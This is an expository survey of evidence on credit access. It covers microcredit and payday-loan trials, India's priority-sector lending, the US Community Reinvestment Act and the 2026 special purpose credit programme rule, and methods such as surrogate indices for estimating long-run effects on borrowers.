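Banerjee, Breza, Duflo and Kinnan surveyed the Hyderabad households again six years after microcredit arrived, and published the results in 2019. The lender had opened branches in the first neighbourhoods about two years before it opened them in the rest. A political crisis in 2010 then ended microcredit throughout the state, so by the last survey nobody in either group could still get these loans.

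The researchers split households by whether they already ran a business before microcredit arrived. Existing owners in the early neighbourhoods had 35% more business assets than those in the later ones, and about twice the revenue. Early access had almost no effect on the other households. The owners' advantage had grown over time, although the loans that started it had stopped.

The researchers explain this with a fixed cost, like the cost of education in Galor and Zeira's theory. An able owner with little money runs a small business that soon stops growing, and can't adopt a better way of working until they can pay for something large. A loan lets them pay for it, and they can then grow from their own profits. An owner without the ability, or somebody who starts a business only because a loan is on offer, is not held back by such a cost.

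This is the best evidence that brief access to credit can have lasting effects. It also fits Meager's finding that effects were larger but more varied among households with business experience. However, higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher income, and the gains went to the minority of households that already had a business.

### Larger loans in Egypt

Even an experienced business owner can be worse off after taking a loan that is too big. The Egyptian experiment by Bryan and colleagues involved 1,004 business owners who had each repaid at least three loans and been recommended by a loan officer. Half could borrow four times as much as before, and the other half twice as much. The researchers surveyed them about 20 and 30 months later and reached more than 95% each time.

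On average, the larger loans raised monthly profits by 9%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then used the owners' answers to personality and reasoning questions to predict who would gain most.

| | Quarter with the best predicted effects | Quarter with the worst predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the larger loan on profits | +55% | −52% |
| Share for whom loan officers expected a greater risk of default | nearly 45% | 25% |

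These estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 14% to 96% for the gain and 7% to 97% for the loss, but both differ from zero. A lender that saw only the average would have concluded that loan size made little difference. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Larger Loans on Micro-Enterprise Profits in Egypt* reports that the owners who did worst were also less likely to stay in business.

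With the smaller loans, the owners in the worst quarter earned more than those in the best, so past success would have misled a lender deciding who should get a bigger loan. Bryan and colleagues think over-optimism explains this too, because extra risk pays off when owners have little to invest and ruins them when they have a lot. The personality questions separated the two groups, while the kind of data a lender already has on the business and its owner did not. But applicants might answer those questions differently if they knew that a bigger loan depended on their answers.

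Every borrower in the experiment eventually repaid, including those whose profits had halved. Default can lead to prison in Egypt. The lender agreed not to pursue that for people in the study, but borrowers may not have known about the agreement. If a credit score were trained on final repayment, all of these loans would be labeled as successes.

### Loans by phone

Lenders in many poorer countries now approve small loans by phone in minutes, using data such as call and payment records. In Nigeria, Björkegren and colleagues (2022) studied an app-based lender that approved some applicants at random, regardless of their credit scores. About three months later, these applicants reported clearly higher well-being. The researchers could rule out large increases or decreases in income, spending and the ability to cope with shocks.

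Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) studied M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that offers 30-day loans through mobile phones, by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off for borrowing. Those who could borrow were 6 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback such as an illness. This suggests that the loans work as an emergency fund, which helps a household through a setback but is unlikely to change its income years later.

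Delivering loans quickly may itself do some harm. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina found that when a digital lender in Mexico took 20 hours to deliver the money instead of ten, defaults fell by 21%. Some borrowers may have used the delay to reconsider how to use the money. A lender could therefore improve repayment without refusing anyone.

### When expensive credit does harm

The South African loans cost 200% a year and seem to have helped, while Gathergood and colleagues found that British payday loans at around 500% led marginal borrowers into more defaults. Research on the United States is just as divided:

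- Melzer (2011) found that people with easier access to payday lenders had more trouble paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills.
- Skiba and Tobacman (2019) compared first-time applicants on either side of a payday lender's cut-off in Texas, and found that approval roughly doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy.
- Carrell and Zinman (2014) found that access to payday loans worsened the job performance of US Air Force personnel and made them less likely to stay in the service.
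- Morse (2011) found that payday lenders reduced home foreclosures after natural disasters in California.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the loans were used for. A loan that gets somebody through a flood or keeps them in a job prevents a loss bigger than the interest, but one that covers an ordinary shortfall leaves the borrower with the same shortfall next month plus a charge. The repayment schedule matters too. The South African borrowers repaid in four equal instalments, whereas a payday loan is due all at once, and customers often take out another to replace it.

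The harm could occur even if borrowers predict their own behaviour correctly. Allcott and colleagues (2022) asked customers of a large US payday lender how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter guessed too low, but the rest were right on average. Borrowers who correctly predict whether they will borrow again can still misjudge whether they will keep their job or how a default will affect them.

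The studies also measured different things. Gathergood and colleagues had credit files but no data on work or hunger, so they could not tell whether British payday loans helped some people keep their jobs.

### Missing people, short follow-ups and competitors

Surveyors failed to reach 20% of the South African applicants and 30% of those in Manila. Someone who has moved away to escape a debt is hard to find, so the missing people could include those whom the loans hurt most. In both trials, the approved and refused groups were equally likely to answer, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people were missing from each. The South African effect on jobs would vanish only if the employment rate among the approved people whom surveyors missed was about 43 percentage points lower than among the refused people they missed, which is hard to believe. The credit scores covered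 all 787 applicants and were consistent with the survey results.

Short follow-ups are a bigger problem because they can mislead in either direction. A three-month study of the British payday loans would have found a small benefit and missed the later harm. A two-year study in Hyderabad would have missed most of the owners' gains. The South African data on jobs and income stop after a year at most.

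These trials also provide little evidence about how loans affect people who never applied, and they can overstate the total gain when borrowers take business from refused applicants. Suppose a loan brings a market stall an extra $100 a month, including $60 from customers of the stall next door. If the neighbour is in the refused group, the trial will record a difference of $160, although the two stalls together have gained only $40. The South African result has a similar weakness because unemployment there is high, so a job that a borrower keeps may be one that somebody else doesn't get.

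Cai and Szeidl (2024) varied how many firms could get a new loan from one Chinese market to another. Firms with access gained a lot, but their competitors lost about as much, so businesses as a whole showed no detectable gain. Customers benefited from lower prices and better quality.

Loans can also benefit people other than the borrower. After the 2010 crisis in India, lenders that had lost money in Andhra Pradesh cut back in other parts of the country. Breza and Kinnan (2021) found that wages and household consumption fell in the districts that lost the most credit. Trials that add a few borrowers to a market would miss effects like these.

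### Do the people who gain most also repay best?

If the applicants most likely to repay also gained the most from a loan, a lender could rank applicants by their chance of repaying and reach those who benefit most, even if it set its cut-off in the wrong place. The South African experiment allows a rough check of whether they do, because Karlan and Zinman report both repayment and benefits by credit score.

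| Marginal applicants | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid in full | 75% | 68% |
| Lender's profit per loan | 197 rand | 206 rand |
| Effect on being in work | +10.3 points | +9.0 points |
| Effect on going hungry | −9.4 points | −0.6 points |

Applicants with lower scores repaid at least as well as those with higher scores, and the loans may have done more to protect them from hunger. All of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the score, because applicants who were refused despite a high score probably had some other problem that the loan officer had noticed. Still, there is no sign that applicants with higher scores gained more from the loans.

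In Egypt, repayment was unrelated to how much borrowers gained, because everybody repaid. The loan officers expected more defaults among the borrowers who gained most, and at the time officers lost their bonus if less than 97% of their lending was repaid. If the officers had chosen who got the larger loans, they would have steered them away from these borrowers. They did expect these borrowers to increase their revenue, but their pay discouraged them from acting on that knowledge. The lender has since changed its bonuses to reward the profitability of an officer's loans.

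An experiment in Kolkata, India, found a more direct conflict between low default rates and borrowers' long-run profits. Field and colleagues (2013) gave some microcredit clients two months before their first repayment instead of the usual two weeks. The extra time let these clients try investments that were riskier and slower to pay off. They invested more in their businesses and had higher profits nearly three years later, but they also defaulted more often. A lender that looked only at defaults would have withdrawn the loan that was better for its clients' businesses.

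In the British payday data, by contrast, the loans did less damage to people with higher scores. The link between repayment and benefit may therefore depend on the loan. When most of the effect on borrowers comes from the harm of defaulting, as with payday loans, people who are likely to repay will do better. But their chance of repaying is a much weaker predictor of how much they gain when the effect comes mostly from how they use the money.

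The evidence does not settle the question for lending as a whole, because most of these trials covered people close to a cut-off or long-standing customers whom loan officers had picked. The Nigerian lender approved people across the whole range of scores, but three months was too short to see who would be better off in the long run.

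## What have preferential lending programmes achieved?

The randomised trials each covered at most a few thousand borrowers. Governments have steered credit on a far larger scale, by requiring or encouraging banks to lend to people and firms they would otherwise neglect. Nobody assigned these programmes at random, so the best evidence comes from sudden changes in who qualified.

### India's 40% rule

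India requires banks to place at least 40% of their credit in a "priority sector". Around 2000, the period that Banerjee and Duflo (2014) studied in *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?*, the sector included farming, agricultural processing, transport and small industry. A bank that missed the target had to lend money to government agencies at very low rates. Banks also had to charge priority borrowers the same interest rate as everyone else, so they could not charge more to cover the cost of serving them.

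The rule seems to have changed how banks lent. The state-owned bank in the study ended every year with close to 40% of its lending in the priority sector, which suggests that it lent there because it had to. Earlier work by the same researchers found that staff and administration cost Indian public banks about 1.5 rupees more per 100 rupees lent to that sector.

In January 1998, the government widened its definition of small industry by raising the limit on a firm's investment in plant and machinery from 6.5 million rupees (about $144,000) to 30 million. Two years later, it cut the limit to 10 million, which made many of the newly eligible firms ineligible again.

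### Do firms expand or just switch lenders?

A firm will take cheap credit whether or not it was short of money. Suppose it uses 100 of working capital, borrowing 60 from a bank at 16% interest and 40 from other lenders at 40%. The bank then offers another 20.

If the firm could already borrow as much as it wanted at 40%, it would have expanded until an extra rupee earned only 40%. It will use the 20 of cheap credit to pay off expensive loans, save 4.8 a year in interest and produce what it did before. If the other lenders had refused to lend it more than 40, the firm will keep their money, work with 120 and sell more. Profit rises in both cases, but sales rise only if the firm faced a credit constraint. The exception is a firm that has already replaced all its expensive loans, which may expand on cheap credit even if it was never constrained.

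Banerjee and Duflo applied this test to the loan files of 249 firms, 93 of which were in the newly eligible range. The bank responded to both reforms. Among firms with more than 10 million rupees of machinery, the average credit limit grew by 9% a year before 1998, by 15% in 1998 and 1999, and not at all after the government excluded them again. Interest rates did not move differently for larger and smaller firms.

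The table shows how sales changed for the firms whose eligibility changed, compared with the other firms. Each figure is the difference in sales after a year, relative to what earlier growth rates would have implied.

| | Eligibility widened, 1998 | Eligibility narrowed, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms whose credit limit changed | +21% | −33% |
| Firms whose credit limit stayed the same | +1% | −9% |
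| All firms | +7% | −13% |

The two figures in the first row are of borderline statistical significance, and the others could easily be due to chance. The second row helps check whether the growth came from other benefits of small-industry status, which included tax breaks and the sole right to make certain products. If it had, firms with unchanged limits should have grown too. Sales also rose among firms still using other sources of finance, so the bank's credit had not simply replaced those sources.

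The weak point is the separate analysis of firms whose limits changed, about a third of the observations. In 1998 the reform had no visible effect on how often the bank changed a limit. But after 2000, the share of the largest firms whose limits the bank cut rose from zero to 12%. If loan officers chose firms whose sales were already falling, part of the 33% drop led to the cuts rather than resulting from them.

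An extra 100 rupees of credit is estimated to have raised a firm's profit by about 90 rupees after interest, at a time when savers were earning 10% or less. But this figure is the difference between two noisy estimates, the effects of credit on sales and on costs. A 1% increase in credit raised sales by 0.76% and costs by 0.70%. If costs had risen by 0.79% instead, there would have been no gain, and the margin of error is much wider than that difference. A direct estimate from profits is almost the same, but it leaves out firms that made a loss.

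To explain why the bank had not already made such profitable loans, Banerjee and Duflo point to the loan officers, whose superiors could easily see how much they lent and whether clients repaid, but not whether a loan was productive. In 1999 the officers left 65% of credit limits unchanged, although the economy was growing by over 12% a year before adjusting for inflation. The bank's ordinary lending decisions also seem to have favoured weaker firms, perhaps because officers lent to struggling clients to keep them from defaulting.

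This evidence does not establish that the 40% rule itself raised output. The gains came from extending the preference to larger firms. The smallest firms, for which it was designed, had always been eligible and now had to share the bank's priority lending with the larger ones. Growth in their credit limits slowed from 11% to 7.5% a year, but their sales kept growing at about 15%.

### Defaults, small firms and elections

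More lending did not lead to widespread defaults, but the evidence is thin. Among the larger firms, 1% of loans went bad in 1998 and 1999, and 7% of the remaining loans did in the next two years. The figure for small firms was 5% in both periods. Banerjee and Duflo consider the difference very small. With only 93 larger firms in the sample, 7% is six or seven firms, so it is hard to tell a real increase from chance.

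A size limit can also discourage growth. After 2000, a firm with 9.9 million rupees of machinery would lose its priority status if it bought another machine for 200,000 rupees. Bhue, Prabhala and Tantri studied a later change in the limits and found that firms close to the line held back investment in plant and machinery. A programme can therefore relieve firms' shortage of credit while discouraging them from using that credit to expand.

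Political control creates a different problem. Cole (2009) found that farm lending by India's government-owned banks grew 5 to 10 percentage points faster in election years, with the largest increases in districts where the election was close. Private banks did not follow this pattern. Repayment worsened, and farm output did not measurably rise. By Banerjee and Duflo's test, the extra money must have replaced other loans or paid for something other than farming.

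In 2008 the Indian government cancelled the debts of millions of farmers. Giné and Kanz (2018) found that this had no effect on productivity, wages or consumption, but defaults rose afterwards in the districts where the government had cancelled the most debt. Defaults also became more closely tied to elections, which suggests that farmers were waiting for another cancellation. These defaults make it harder for farmers who would repay to borrow.

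### Branches in places without a bank

Between 1977 and 1990, India's central bank let a bank open a branch in a place that already had one only if it opened four in places that had none. Before 1977, states that already had many banks got more of the new rural branches. Under the rule, states with few banks got more of them, and after 1990 the old pattern returned.

Burgess and Pande (2005) used these two reversals to estimate the branches' effects. Rural poverty fell faster in the less-banked states while the rule was in force, and output outside farming grew. Their estimates imply that the programme reduced poverty substantially, even though many loans were not repaid.

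The comparison works only if nothing else changed for the less-banked states at the same two dates. In a 2006 comment, Panagariya argued that the licensing rule could not explain the pattern of new branches. The government also extended its main scheme of subsidised loans for poor rural families to the whole country in 1980, and much of that money passed through the same branches. Branches also take deposits, so even a sound estimate would not isolate the effect of credit.

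Fulford (2013) followed consumption for longer and found that better access to rural branches first raised household consumption, but that consumption later fell back. His explanation is that households need less savings once they can borrow. Suppose a family keeps 1,000 rupees in grain and cash for emergencies. Once it can borrow in a bad year, it needs only 400, so it spends the other 600. Its consumption rises for a while, then falls because it has fewer assets and some interest to pay. The family may still be glad of the bank, because it no longer has to go without to hold so large a reserve. But as in the loan trials, the measured effect depends on when the study ends.

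Evidence from a newer policy supports the case for branches. In 2005 the central bank began to favour districts with more people per branch than the national average. Young compared districts just above and just below that average and found more lending and faster local growth in those that qualified. This comparison is less likely to be confounded than the one between states, but it covers only the first few years and mostly concerns private banks, which may choose their borrowers differently.

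### The Community Reinvestment Act

Under the main US programme, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators rate how well a bank serves the poorer parts of the areas where it takes deposits, but they set no fixed target. A bad rating can hold up a merger or a new branch. Loans count towards the rating if the borrower or the neighbourhood has an income below 80% of the local median. Mortgage companies that take no deposits are exempt.

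The 80% line lets researchers compare neighbourhoods that are almost equally poor. Bhutta (2011) found that the Act increased bank mortgage lending just below the line, but only modestly and mainly in large cities.

Ding and Nakamura studied Philadelphia-area neighbourhoods that lost their eligibility under the Community Reinvestment Act in 2014. New metropolitan boundaries had changed the local median income used to decide eligibility, but the neighbourhoods themselves had not changed. Banks covered by the Act cut their home-purchase lending there by 10% or more. Exempt lenders replaced about half of the missing loans, often with government-insured mortgages that cost borrowers more. So the Act had affected the choice of lender and the terms for about half of these loans, and the rest would not have been made without it.

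Economists have long disagreed about whether the Act led to bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues (2012) found that banks lent about 5% more around the time of an examination, and that loans from those periods defaulted about 15% more often. If the banks' usual loans were no riskier than before, each extra loan was about four times as likely to default as a usual one. For every 100 loans they would otherwise have made, banks made 105, with 1.05 × 1.15 ≈ 1.21 times as many defaults, so the five extra loans produced about 21% as many defaults as the usual 100.

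Reid and colleagues replied that the Act was an unlikely cause of the additional lending, because much of it went to borrowers and areas that did not count in a bank's examination. Avery and Brevoort (2015) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the eligibility line and found little sign of riskier lending or more defaults. They also found lower delinquency in areas served mainly by banks subject to the Act than in areas served by exempt lenders. These studies make it unlikely that the Act caused much of the subprime crisis, but they do not show whether the last few loans made before an examination benefit the borrowers.

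The terms of a loan may matter to borrowers as much as its approval. Begley and Purnanandam (2021) used complaints to regulators to measure the quality of banks' services, and found more fraud, mis-selling and poor service in areas that the Act targets, especially those with many minority residents. Examiners who count loans give a bank credit even for mortgages it explained badly.

### Special purpose credit programmes

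The Community Reinvestment Act encourages lending based on income and location. A US lender that wants to favour applicants by race or sex needs an exception from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 1976 Congress created an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which meet "special social needs". Under the regulations that applied until July 2026, a bank could reserve such a programme for Black first-time buyers, for example, and give them a lower cut-off for approval or help with the deposit. The bank had to write a plan and identify a group that "probably would not receive such credit" under its normal standards, or would get it on worse terms.

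Few for-profit lenders used the exception. One consumer group blamed regulators for never making clear that using it was lawful. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations, issued advice on designing a programme, and in 2022 several agencies jointly encouraged lenders to use the exception.

Policy has since reversed. In March 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac ordered both to end their programmes. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) then rewrote the conditions for any programme that a for-profit lender offers or takes part in:

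- The lender "shall not use the race, color, national origin, or sex" of applicants to decide who is eligible.
- It may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance. But for each borrower it must have evidence that, without the programme, the person "would not receive such credit as a result of those specific characteristics".
- The programme must serve people whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Offering a cheaper loan to people who could already get an expensive one no longer qualifies.
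- The written plan must explain why a programme without such criteria could not meet the same need.

In June 2026 the bureau withdrew its 2020 advice, which it called "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August, seven federal agencies rescinded the 2022 guidance (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

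The new limits do not apply to non-profit organisations' own programmes or to those authorised by federal or state law. A bank can still favour particular neighbourhoods or income levels if people of any race or sex who meet those criteria can apply, and if it has not chosen the criteria as a stand-in for race or sex.

### The arguments over the new rule

The bureau reasons that a programme reserved for one group discriminates against everyone else, and is justified only if the programme's members can't get credit because of the characteristic they share. Since the law already forbids lenders to refuse anyone for their race or sex, the bureau found no evidence that anyone would go without credit for that reason. It adds that fair-lending law and credit markets have changed a great deal since 1976, and that the Supreme Court has recently struck down race-conscious policies in other fields.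 It did not decide whether the exception is unconstitutional.

In comments on the draft, opponents argued that Congress gave the bureau power to set standards for these programmes, not to impose standards that no lender could meet. They said that to accept a borrower under the new conditions, a bank would have to show that it would otherwise have refused that person because of, for example, their religion, which would be an admission of illegal discrimination. They also said that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restrains governments, not private lenders. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes for historically underserved groups.

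The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about what the programmes are meant to repair. The bureau has in mind lenders who reject applicants for being Black, while its critics are thinking of lenders who reject applicants for a low score or a small deposit when earlier discrimination left their families with less money. One commenter put the typical white family's wealth at about $300,000 and the typical Black family's at $45,000. A lender who accurately applied a neutral rule would still refuse many more Black applicants than white ones.

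The same regulation also removes disparate-impact claims, another way of challenging such refusals, which it had allowed for decades. These claims challenge a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group without a good business reason. The bureau now says the Act does not authorise them, because its text, unlike that of some other civil rights laws, has no language about effects. The change matters most for loans other than mortgages, because the Supreme Court has accepted similar claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

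Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed the first in Washington in May, with a community group and two firms that test lending models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. In the complaint, NFHA (2026) argues that the bureau's reading contradicts fifty years of decisions by Congress, regulators and courts.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), they argue that special purpose programmes address documented disparities and help to overcome past and present discrimination. They also object to the end of disparate-impact claims and to the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, which had stopped lenders from keeping branches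 and advertising out of Black neighbourhoods.

### What a neutral programme would change

How much does a bank lose by selecting borrowers by neighbourhood when it can no longer select them by race? Suppose it normally requires a 0.8 probability of repayment and wants to lower this to 0.7 for some applicants. Applicants between these two thresholds repay 75% of the time on average, so the bank loses an average of 0.25 per loan. The city has 600 such applicants, 150 of them Black. The neighbourhoods the bank would choose have 100, 60 of them Black.

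| Who can use the lower cut-off | Loans | Cost to the lender | Black borrowers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants only | 150 | 37.5 | 150 |
| Everyone in the chosen neighbourhoods | 100 | 25 | 60 |
| Everyone in the city | 600 | 150 | 150 |

Opening the programme to the whole city costs four times as much and reaches four times as many people, so a fixed budget of 37.5 pays for 150 loans under either version. If the bank picks borrowers at random from the whole city, about 38 of the loans go to Black borrowers instead of all 150. In this example the ban changes who the programme helps, but not how many. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the excluded borrowers would have gained more from a loan or have a stronger claim to one.

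Data on these programmes could help answer the first of these questions, but supporters have not always asked for the right kind. One consumer group told the bureau that a programme's impact is easy to measure by counting how many more people in the targeted group receive credit. That count would also rise if the loans went to people who could not afford them.

### Which designs reached constrained borrowers?

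Banerjee and Duflo's test for credit constraints allows a rough comparison of the programmes. India's 1998 reform reached constrained firms, though not the smallest ones. Farm credit in election years mostly did not reach constrained borrowers. The branch rule probably reached them, since it sent banks to places that had none, although some villagers must have used the new loans to pay off moneylenders. Around Philadelphia, perhaps half of the loans that depended on the Community Reinvestment Act went to people no other lender would have served.

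What special purpose programmes achieve depends on the details, because belonging to a group doesn't mean a person can't borrow. The bureau sensibly requires that participants would otherwise be refused credit, but one lender's refusal doesn't prove that all others would refuse too. Demanding proof of an illegal motive would exclude most people who meet this requirement.

The more successful programmes defined a broad class of borrowers and let banks choose among them, while the least successful one left the timing to politicians. These design choices plausibly explain the difference in results, but the evidence comes from a handful of cases in two countries.

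It is much less clear how long the benefits last. When the government excluded the larger Indian firms in 2000, their sales fell by at least as much as they had risen, which suggests that two years of extra credit had not raised them permanently. Business owners in Hyderabad, by contrast, kept pulling ahead of their neighbours after microcredit was no longer available. How borrowers used the money may explain the difference. The Indian bank's credit lines paid for stock and wages, which a firm has to finance again every few months, whereas a better machine bought with a loan can keep earning money after the lender leaves.

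Banerjee and Duflo's records end in 2002, too soon to know whether the firms recovered. Studies of the Community Reinvestment Act usually measure only whether people got a mortgage and kept up the payments for the first few years. The work on rural branches covers several decades, but it compares states and districts rather than following individual borrowers. It therefore can't distinguish a village where poor families used loans to become richer from one where the gains went to their better-off neighbours.

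## How can the long-run effects of a lending rule be estimated?

Finding out whether a lending rule makes borrowers better off requires following them for years and comparing them with similar people who were refused. US lenders run many tests on their models, but these tests don't cover what happens to borrowers after the decision to lend.

### What lenders test now

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described a team that does this work. These teams review a model's inputs for any that closely track race or another protected characteristic. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, they also compare the results for different groups. One common measure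 is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 40% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.5. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally don't know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

If the gap is too large, many lenders search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most do this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1 or 2% of the required performance. Other lenders accept no loss of performance.

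None of the tests that Black and colleagues describe follows borrowers after the decision. The closest is one institution's check, which compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rates. If the model doesn't make the disparity worse, the institution considers it low-risk. This check doesn't measure borrowers' incomes or wealth, and past default rates leave out everyone who was refused. A lender could choose between two models with the same accuracy and the same approval gap without noticing that one approves applicants who gain much more from their loans.

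Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, so some of those lenders may do more. But participants said they did the work mainly because regulators examined it, and the CFPB has since removed disparate-impact claims from its rules. Lenders have even less reason to conduct long-run tests that no regulator has asked for.

### Approving some applicants at random

The most reliable method is to approve some marginal applicants at random, as the lenders in South Africa and Manila did, and follow everyone. Some approved applicants won't take the loan, and some refused ones will borrow elsewhere, so researchers adjust for the difference in borrowing:

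effect of a loan = (average outcome if approved − average outcome if refused) / (share who borrow if approved − share who borrow if refused).

Suppose that after ten years the approved group is on average $1,500 wealthier than the refused group, and that 70% of the approved group borrowed compared with 20% of the refused group. The estimated effect of borrowing is then $1,500 / (0.7 − 0.2) = $3,000. This estimate applies to marginal applicants who borrowed because the lender approved them, and it assumes that approval affects wealth only through the loan.

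Long-run effects on wealth are hard to detect because wealth varies so much between people. Suppose its standard deviation is $60,000 and a loan adds $5,000. If everyone in the approved group borrows and nobody in the refused group does, the lender needs about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If approval raises borrowing by only 50 percentage points, the average difference between the groups halves and the number needed quadruples, to about 9,000 in each. The South African experiment, with 787 applicants, was far too small to detect an effect of this size.

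If a lender randomly refuses some applicants once, most of them will probably have borrowed from somebody within ten years. The experiment then compares people who got credit early with people who got it late, which does not measure the effect of a rule that refuses the same people every year. To estimate that effect, the lender would have to keep refusing one group for years, which is much harder to justify than a single random decision.

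Following applicants over time is easier than it used to be. If a lender kept a list of the loan decisions it made at random, a statistical agency could, with permission, match that list to linked credit and tax records like those Bakker and colleagues used. The lender wouldn't need to survey anyone, and it would lose track of fewer people than it would with a survey.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

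A lender's strict cut-off creates something close to an experiment. If the cut-off is 620, someone who scores 619 is much like someone who scores 620, but only the second is approved for a loan. Suppose average wealth ten years later rises smoothly with the score, reaches $41,000 just below the cut-off and jumps to $42,800 just above it. If the share of people with a loan jumps from 20% to 80% at the same point, the estimated effect of a loan is $1,800 / 0.6 = $3,000. Gathergood and colleagues used this method to study British payday loans.

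The comparison fails if people can control which side of the cut-off an applicant falls on. A loan officer might re-enter an application until a favoured customer passes, and the people just above the cut-off would then differ from those just below it. Researchers check for this by looking for an unusual number of applicants just above the cut-off and a shortage just below. The method also fails if something else changes at the same score. If other lenders use 620 as well, the jump in wealth includes the effects of their loans.

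Even a sound comparison at a cut-off of 620 gives the effect only for people near that score. A lender considering lowering its cut-off to 580 needs to know the effect on people who score between 580 and 619. Another lender's cut-off at 580 could supply a second point on the outcome curve, as long as the two lenders have similar customers and offer similar loans. Random approval is more flexible because the lender can choose how far below the cut-off to go.

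### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Both methods still take ten years to measure a ten-year effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which they first circulated in 2019, combine several early outcomes, or surrogates, to estimate the later effect sooner. In lending, Y could be wealth after ten years, S a set of outcomes after one year, and X what the lender knew about applicants beforehand. The method needs two sets of data. The new experiment contains X, S and the random decision, while older records contain X, S and Y. From the older records, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average later wealth of people with given early outcomes and characteristics:

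μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, older records].

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If approval was completely random, the estimated long-run effect is

E[μ(S, X) | approved] − E[μ(S, X) | refused].

This equals the true effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same X, approval is unrelated to how they would have done with or without the loan. Random approval guarantees this.
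- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same S and X, later wealth is unrelated to whether the lender approved them. The loan must therefore work entirely through the early outcomes that researchers measured.
- **Comparability:** people with the same S and X have the same distribution of later wealth in the older records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the later outcomes for one location, Riverside, and tried to estimate the programme's effect there from early outcomes and the records of three other locations. The true effect was a 6.4-point rise in the average employment rate over the nine years.

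| Early data used | Average effect over that period | Surrogate index estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure. But without assuming surrogacy, the same data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Researchers also can't check the surrogacy and comparability assumptions until they have the experiment's late outcomes, which the method is meant to replace.

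### A higher score without a higher income

A borrower's credit score after one year is a much worse guide to their wealth after ten years than early employment is to later employment, because a loan can raise the score without raising income.

Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and would have $100,000 in wealth after ten years, while the other half have low incomes and would have $40,000. In the older records, 80% of people with good scores have high incomes, compared with 30% of people with poor scores. After ten years, people with good scores would therefore have $88,000 on average, and people with poor scores would have $58,000.

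The lender now approves half of a new group of applicants at random. A year later, 60% of the approved applicants have good scores because their repayments have improved their records, compared with 40% of the refused applicants. The loans don't change anyone's income, and the interest reduces a borrower's later wealth by $500.

| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a good score after one year | 40% | 60% |
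| Wealth predicted by the surrogate index | $70,000 | $76,000 |
| Actual wealth of people with good scores | $88,000 | $77,500 |
| Actual wealth of people with poor scores | $58,000 | $57,500 |
| Actual average wealth | $70,000 | $69,500 |

The index predicts a gain of $6,000, but the loan costs borrowers $500. Surrogacy fails because a good score no longer predicts the same long-run outcome in both groups. Some approved applicants have good scores only because they had a loan to repay. About $5,300 of the $6,500 error comes from this failure, according to Athey and colleagues' formulas. The other $1,200 comes from a failure of comparability, since nobody in the older records had a score raised by a loan like this one.

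Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. People who click on an informative advert are more likely to buy the product, but a clickbait advert can get many more clicks without making anyone want the product. They recommend using several early outcomes. In the loan example, adding income would remove most of the error. Among people with the same income, the score is unrelated to wealth, so the index would correctly give the score no weight and would miss only the $500 of interest.

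One year of income data can understate a loan's long-run benefit, because someone who borrows to retrain may earn less at first. An index that used only the first year's score and income could count that loan as a failure.

### How well do early outcomes predict late ones?

Tests of the index outside lending give mixed results. Bernard (2020), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, used two Colombian experiments that paid students to stay in education. The index worked well for effects four or five years ahead, but poorly over longer periods, when important early outcomes were missing. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) extended the test to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This was probably in part because it lacked some of the early outcomes through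 which the programmes worked.

Other research gives reasons to expect overestimates. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in older records may have received later investments, and the index attributes the resulting gains to their early outcomes. In lending, a good early score often leads to a mortgage. If the mortgage builds wealth, the index will include that gain in its prediction for new borrowers, even if they never get a mortgage. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences between people can also inflate the estimate. For example, a careful person may have both a high score and high savings without one causing the other.

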